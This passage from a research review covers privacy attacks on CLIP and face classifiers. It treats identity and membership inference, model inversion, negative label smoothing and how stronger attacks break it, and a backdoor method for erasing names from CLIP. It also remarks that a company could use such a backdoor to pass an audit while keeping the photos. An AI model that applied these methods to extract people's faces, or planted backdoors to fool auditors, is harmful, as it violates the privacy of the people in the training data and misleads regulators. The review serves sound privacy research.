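The larger study by Webster and Furon found no clear relationship either. In their repeat of the IDIA at a 1% false-positive rate, the large ViT-H-14 had the lowest detection rate, 44.6%, while the much smaller ViT-B/32 had 54.5%. The extraction attack also recovered far fewer names from ViT-H-14 than from ViT-B/32 at 99.5% precision. The trade-off holds almost by definition for recognizing famous people, because the IDIA measures that ability directly, but there is little evidence so far that it holds for general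 ability. The number of photos in the training data has a much clearer effect.

### Tests that use only a name

To use the IDIA, a person worried about their privacy has to send photos of their face to a company they distrust. *TUNI* (Li, Cheng and Jia, 2024) proposes a test that uses only the person's name. It starts from random noise and changes the image over 1,000 steps to bring its embedding as close as possible to that of the name. After 100 runs, the test records how close the images got and how much their embeddings differ from one another. It does the same for 50 strings of gibberish, which were almost certainly not in the training data. Four anomaly detectors are trained on the gibberish results, and if at least three of them classify the name's results as unusual, the test reports that CLIP was trained on the person's photos.

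On the Darmstadt group's CC3M models, TUNI was right 90 to 95% of the time for the ResNet designs and 68 to 69% for ViT-B/32. Li and colleagues report that it beat the IDIA throughout, but they gave the IDIA only three photos per person instead of 30. Their version of the IDIA found about 40% of people whether the training data held one photo of each person or 75, whereas in the original experiments the number of training photos made a very large difference.

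TUNI's false positives are a bigger concern. For ResNet-50, it found 98% of the people in the data, and about 86% of the people it flagged were actually in the data. With 100 people in each group, that means roughly 16 false positives for every 100 people outside the data, and about 25 for ViT-B/32. Gibberish may be a poor stand-in for the name of someone who isn't in the data. Real names consist of familiar parts, so the results for a real name may look unusual compared with those for random symbols even if the model never trained on that person.

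A successor to TUNI extends the test to models that match sound with text. Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, correctly classified 91 to 93% of speakers in LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, without using their voices. They say the method needs gradients, so it would not work on a model offered only through an ordinary online service. Their name-only results for CLIP match TUNI's almost digit for digit despite some changed settings, so they add no independent support. In a separate test where only 10% of the people were in the training data, they report detecting 90% of those people with a false-positive rate of 3.2%. They used only models they could train from scratch, because they consider it too uncertain who is in the training data of public models such as those trained on LAION.

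Image generators can be tested without photos of the person or access to gradients. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used generators to make four portraits for each of 1,269 public figures' names and four for a slightly altered version of each name, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. If a generator has learned someone's face, the four portraits should resemble one another and differ from those it makes for other names. For SDXL-Base, a version of Stable Diffusion, a real name looked more "learned" than an altered one in 86% of random pairings, compared with 50% for guessing. For the more famous half of the names, the figure was 95%. Three other generators gave 77 to 79%. The test detects faces that the generator can reproduce, so it can miss other people whose photos were in the training data. For the least famous tenth of the names, it did about as well as guessing.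 Alper and colleagues advise against relying on it alone to decide whether a generator has memorized a particular person.

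## Defences, removal and legal claims

The Darmstadt group also worked on defences. It changed a classifier's training labels to hinder model inversion, and it overwrote what CLIP had learned about a person's name or face to stop the IDIA.

### Label smoothing with a negative factor

Label smoothing, which replaces the usual training targets of 1 and 0 with softer ones, often makes a classifier more accurate. In *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023), Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting found that it also makes model inversion easier, and that smoothing in the opposite direction makes it harder. The formula is:

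target for class c = (1 − α) × (ordinary target for class c) + α ÷ C

Here C is the number of classes (530 for FaceScrub) and α is the smoothing factor. An α of 0.1 gives the right person a target of 0.9002 and each other person 0.0002. An α of −0.05 gives the right person 1.0499 and each other person −0.0001. The model never reaches the targets for the negative α because scores can't go above 1 or below 0.

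During training, the gradient on each logit is the score minus the target. Suppose the right person already has a score of 0.99. With α = 0.1, that score is above the target, so training pushes the logit down. With α = −0.05, the score is below the target, and training keeps pushing the logit up however close the score gets to 1.

A toy experiment in the paper, using three classes of points on a plane, shows how label smoothing affects an attack. The attack started from a point in one class and moved it until the model assigned more than 95% confidence to another class. With ordinary labels, this took 763 steps and ended 3.23 units from the nearest training point. With positive smoothing, it took 3,113 steps but ended only 0.65 units away, because the model was confident only close to its training data. With negative smoothing, the model was confident almost everywhere except at the borders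 between classes, so the attack succeeded after 53 steps, just across the border and far from any training point.

The researchers then ran Plug & Play against ResNet-152 face classifiers. They compared negative smoothing with two older defences, MID and BiDO, which limit how much a model's internal features depend on the input image.

| Training method | FaceScrub: model accuracy | FaceScrub: attack accuracy | CelebA: model accuracy | CelebA: attack accuracy |
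|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 94.9% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 81.8% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 97.4% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 92.9% |
| Smoothing, α = −0.05 | 91.5% | 14.3% | 83.6% | 26.4% |
| MID | 91.1% | 92.0% | 80.4% | 78.0% |
| BiDO | 87.1% | 45.4% | 79.9% | 63.7% |

Negative smoothing lowered accuracy by about three and a half percentage points on each dataset, but this drop doesn't explain the protection. When the team stopped training an ordinary FaceScrub model early, at 91.7% accuracy, the attack still reached 89.7%.

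The case against positive smoothing is weaker, because the smoothed models were also better at recognizing people. With ten training photos per person, smoothing raised attack accuracy on FaceScrub from 42.6% to 60.4%, but it also raised the model's own accuracy from 66.1% to 81.5%. When the team stopped training early to bring the models to similar accuracy, the smoothed FaceScrub model leaked slightly less than the ordinary one. On CelebA, the smoothed model still leaked more, but it was also somewhat more accurate. Much of the extra leakage may come from the smoothed models learning the faces better.

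The team also had annotators compare the defences. For 150 people from each dataset, they saw real photos and three reconstructions, one from each defended model, and picked the reconstruction that looked least like the person. On CelebA, they picked the negatively smoothed model's reconstruction in 72% of cases. On FaceScrub, they picked it in 48%, BiDO's in 35% and MID's in 17%. The FaceScrub result favours negative smoothing by much less than the attack accuracies do.

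### Where the defence failed

Some results in the paper already suggested that negative smoothing obstructs the attacker's search more than it removes information. When the team ran the search from the same starting faces, without the final selection, attack accuracy was 83.3% on the ordinary model and 17.1% on the negatively smoothed one, where successive gradients often pointed in unrelated or even opposite directions. An attack that uses only the predicted class, not the scores, avoids this problem. In a test on smaller images, one such attack reached 49.0% accuracy without the defence and 48.7% with it. The defence's effect also varied with the type of network. For a DenseNet-121 trained on CelebA, negative smoothing lowered the accuracy of Plug & Play only from 76.5% to 72.7%.

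Struppek and colleagues tried to break their own defence by changing the Plug & Play attack in six ways, one at a time. Switching to cross-entropy loss raised attack accuracy on the defended FaceScrub model from 14.3% to 23.6%, and increasing the learning rate tenfold raised it to 19.4%, but they did not test these two changes together.

Smith and colleagues later changed only the attack's loss and learning rate, keeping the same generator and target models. Cross-entropy with a higher learning rate reached 46.7% on their defended FaceScrub ResNet-152. Their best version used negative smoothing in the attack's loss, setting the target for the targeted person to about 1.05. Even when that person's score reaches 1, the gradient on their logit is still about −0.05, so the search continues.

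| Target model | Defence | Standard attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, FaceScrub | None | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-152, FaceScrub | Negative smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-152, CelebA | None | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| ResNet-152, CelebA | Negative smoothing | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| DenseNet-169, FaceScrub | None | 89.0% | 97.8% |
| DenseNet-169, FaceScrub | Negative smoothing | 20.8% | 83.9% |
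| DenseNet-169, CelebA | None | 50.3% | 67.4% |
| DenseNet-169, CelebA | Negative smoothing | 52.8% | 61.1% |

The defence still halved attack accuracy for the CelebA ResNet-152. For the other three models, it lowered the strongest attack's accuracy by only 6 to 28 points. The defended models may leak more than these results show, since Smith and colleagues tried only two alternative attacks. Other recent defences had the same weakness. Attack accuracy against Trap-MID, which plants decoy patterns in the model to mislead the search, rose from 40.1% to 87.3% on FaceScrub.

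Smith and colleagues also scored these images with their more robust evaluation classifier. Measured attack accuracy was lower than with the first classifier, at 46.3% instead of 82.3% for the undefended FaceScrub ResNet-152 under the standard attack, and 47.6% instead of 69.2% for the negatively smoothed model under the strongest attack. They don't treat either classifier as the truth, but the defence looks broken with both. Even with the more robust classifier, accuracy against the smoothed model rose from 6.9% under the standard attack to 47.6% under the strongest.

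### A link between privacy and robustness

Struppek and colleagues also reported that negative smoothing makes a model more robust, or harder to fool with adversarial examples. In a standard test on the FaceScrub ResNet-152, the share of images on which an attack could cause a wrong answer fell from 100% to 13.9%. But the same method succeeded on 98.5% of images when it aimed for one particular wrong answer, which should be harder. The 13.9% therefore reflects a search that got stuck, much as Plug & Play's did. Smith and colleagues tested their own negatively smoothed model with a stronger set of attacks, allowing almost exactly the same amount of change to each pixel, and its accuracy fell to zero.

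They argue that making a model more robust makes it less private. A robust model relies on features that people can see, such as the shape of a nose, and an attacker can turn those features into a recognizable portrait. A fragile model relies more on patterns that help with classification but are invisible to people. To test the idea, Smith and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts attack accuracy from a model's accuracy on normal and slightly altered photos. They fitted it to 16 models that were undefended or used one of three older defences, then tested it on 32 others. With the standard attack and evaluator, its predictions were typically off by 28 percentage points. The error fell to 21 points with the stronger attacks, and to 16 when they also used the robust evaluator.

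The last improvement is hard to interpret, because a robust evaluator may favour portraits made from robust models. The 48 models also cover only two datasets and two network designs. Still, the only model that resisted every attack on both datasets fits the theory. Its makers deliberately trained it to be fragile, and attack accuracy on FaceScrub stayed at 5.8%. It recognized 94.1% of normal photos but only 11.9% after pixel changes far too small to see, so it is useful as an experiment but not as a product. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a practical defence can reduce reconstruction without making the model this fragile.

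### Removing a name or a face from CLIP

Retraining a large model without one person's photos takes a lot of computation. In *Defending Our Privacy with Backdoors* (2024), Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues instead edited CLIP in a few minutes by adding a backdoor, a technique that attackers developed. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model respond in a fixed way to a trigger. Here the trigger is a person's name, which the model treats as the word "human". The text encoder then gives "a photo of Anna Keller" almost the same embedding as "a photo of human", and her name no longer matches her face better than other people's names do.

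To install the rule, the team made a copy of the encoder and trained it against the frozen original with this loss:

loss = −(similarity to the original's output on ordinary inputs) − a × (similarity to the neutral embedding on inputs with the trigger) + b × (distance between the new and old weights)

The first term keeps the encoder useful, the second installs the backdoor, and the third discourages large changes. The coefficients a and b weight the last two. The method doesn't need CLIP's original training data. For a name, the team took captions from a public collection and replaced a random word in each with the name, so "A boat on a lake" became "A boat Joe Biden a lake". For a face, they pasted photos of the person at random places in unrelated pictures and trained the image encoder to give these pictures the average embedding of the FaceScrub celebrities. About 30 photos per person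 were enough.

The researchers measured success with the IDIA. They chose celebrities whom the attack had classified as being in the training data, so its true-positive rate started at 100%. The rate fell to zero whether they removed one name or 64 from a ViT-B/32 model. Removing 64 names lowered accuracy on a version of ImageNet by only 0.05 percentage points, or by 0.68 without the penalty on weight changes.

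Faces were harder to remove than names because a face changes with angle, light and age, while a name is always spelled the same way. Face embeddings also lie close together, so it is difficult to move one person's without disturbing others. The IDIA failed completely after the team removed one or two faces, but it succeeded more often as they removed more, and removing 64 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4.73 points. Removing both names and faces brought the IDIA's true-positive rate to zero for every group size, but the loss of accuracy from the image encoder remained.

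A zero on the IDIA is limited evidence that the model has forgotten a person, because the backdoor is designed to break the link between name and face that the IDIA tests. Hintersdorf and colleagues argue that stopping the IDIA also stops membership inference, since the model has then forgotten everything connected with the person. That doesn't follow when they edit only the text encoder. The image encoder is unchanged, and the CLIP paper itself cites a membership inference attack on image encoders that needs no names.

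The researchers acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee and that other names for the same person may still work. For example, removing "Arnold Schwarzenegger" may leave "Terminator" in place. The team rejects a simple name filter because the model's owner would have to distribute the list of protected people with the model. But the edit may also reveal removed names, because in the edited encoder a caption with a removed name has a similarity above 0.99 to the same caption with "human" in its place. Anyone who can compute embeddings could use this to test whether a name had been removed.

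A developer could also delete all names from the captions before training, as the makers of CC3M did. In the CLIP paper, Hintersdorf and colleagues doubt that this would fully prevent identity inference, because a model that learns someone's name has probably learned other things about them. An attacker could replace the candidate names with film roles, jobs, home towns or social media usernames, though the researchers did not test this. They also suggest training models to recognize private information and refuse to reveal it, but note that people disagree about what is private.

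### Using the IDIA to enforce privacy rights

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a person can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them. Hintersdorf and colleagues expect such requests to achieve little with web-scale training data, because someone would have to search hundreds of millions of images and check the matches by hand. They noted in 2024 that nobody seemed to have made such a request. They propose that people run the IDIA first and use a positive result to demand that the company delete their data and leave it out of future training. They also suggest using the result as evidence in court.

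Regulators have acted against companies over face data. Several countries fined Clearview AI, which collected billions of face images from the web for its recognition software. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the models it had trained on users' photos without their specific consent. The CLIP paper cites both as precedents for enforcement, not as examples of the IDIA in use.

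The weight of a "yes" in a legal claim depends on the other evidence. At the rates from Webster and Furon's study, about 50% detection with 1% false positives, a "yes" multiplies the odds by about 50. If other facts suggest a one-in-ten chance that a company trained on someone's photos, a "yes" raises it to about 85%. That is a good reason to make the company answer questions, but a "yes" would be weak as the only proof.

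The test is even less suited to checking whether a company has complied. A company could install a backdoor for the person's name and keep every photo in its training set. The IDIA would then return "no", just as it would if the company had deleted the photos and retrained the model.

European regulators have explained how such attacks affect whether the GDPR covers a model. The law applies only to personal data, so a company may want to argue that its model is anonymous. The Irish Data Protection Commission put this question, among others, to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities. The board answered in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted on 17 December 2024, as the law firm Hunton reported in *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data*.

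In the Opinion, the EDPB (2024) says that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and tells authorities to judge each case separately. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the company or others are reasonably likely to use. In webinar slides, the EDPB secretariat (2025) listed membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction among the attacks that a model should withstand.

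Plug & Play is mainly relevant to direct extraction, because it needs the model's weights, while the IDIA is relevant to queries. An authority would have to ask how likely an attacker is to get the weights and which version of an attack the company had tested. If anyone can download the model, an attacker is certain to be able to get the weights. The version matters because, on the negatively smoothed FaceScrub ResNet-152, the standard Plug & Play attack scores 10.5%, but changing two settings raises this to 69.2%.
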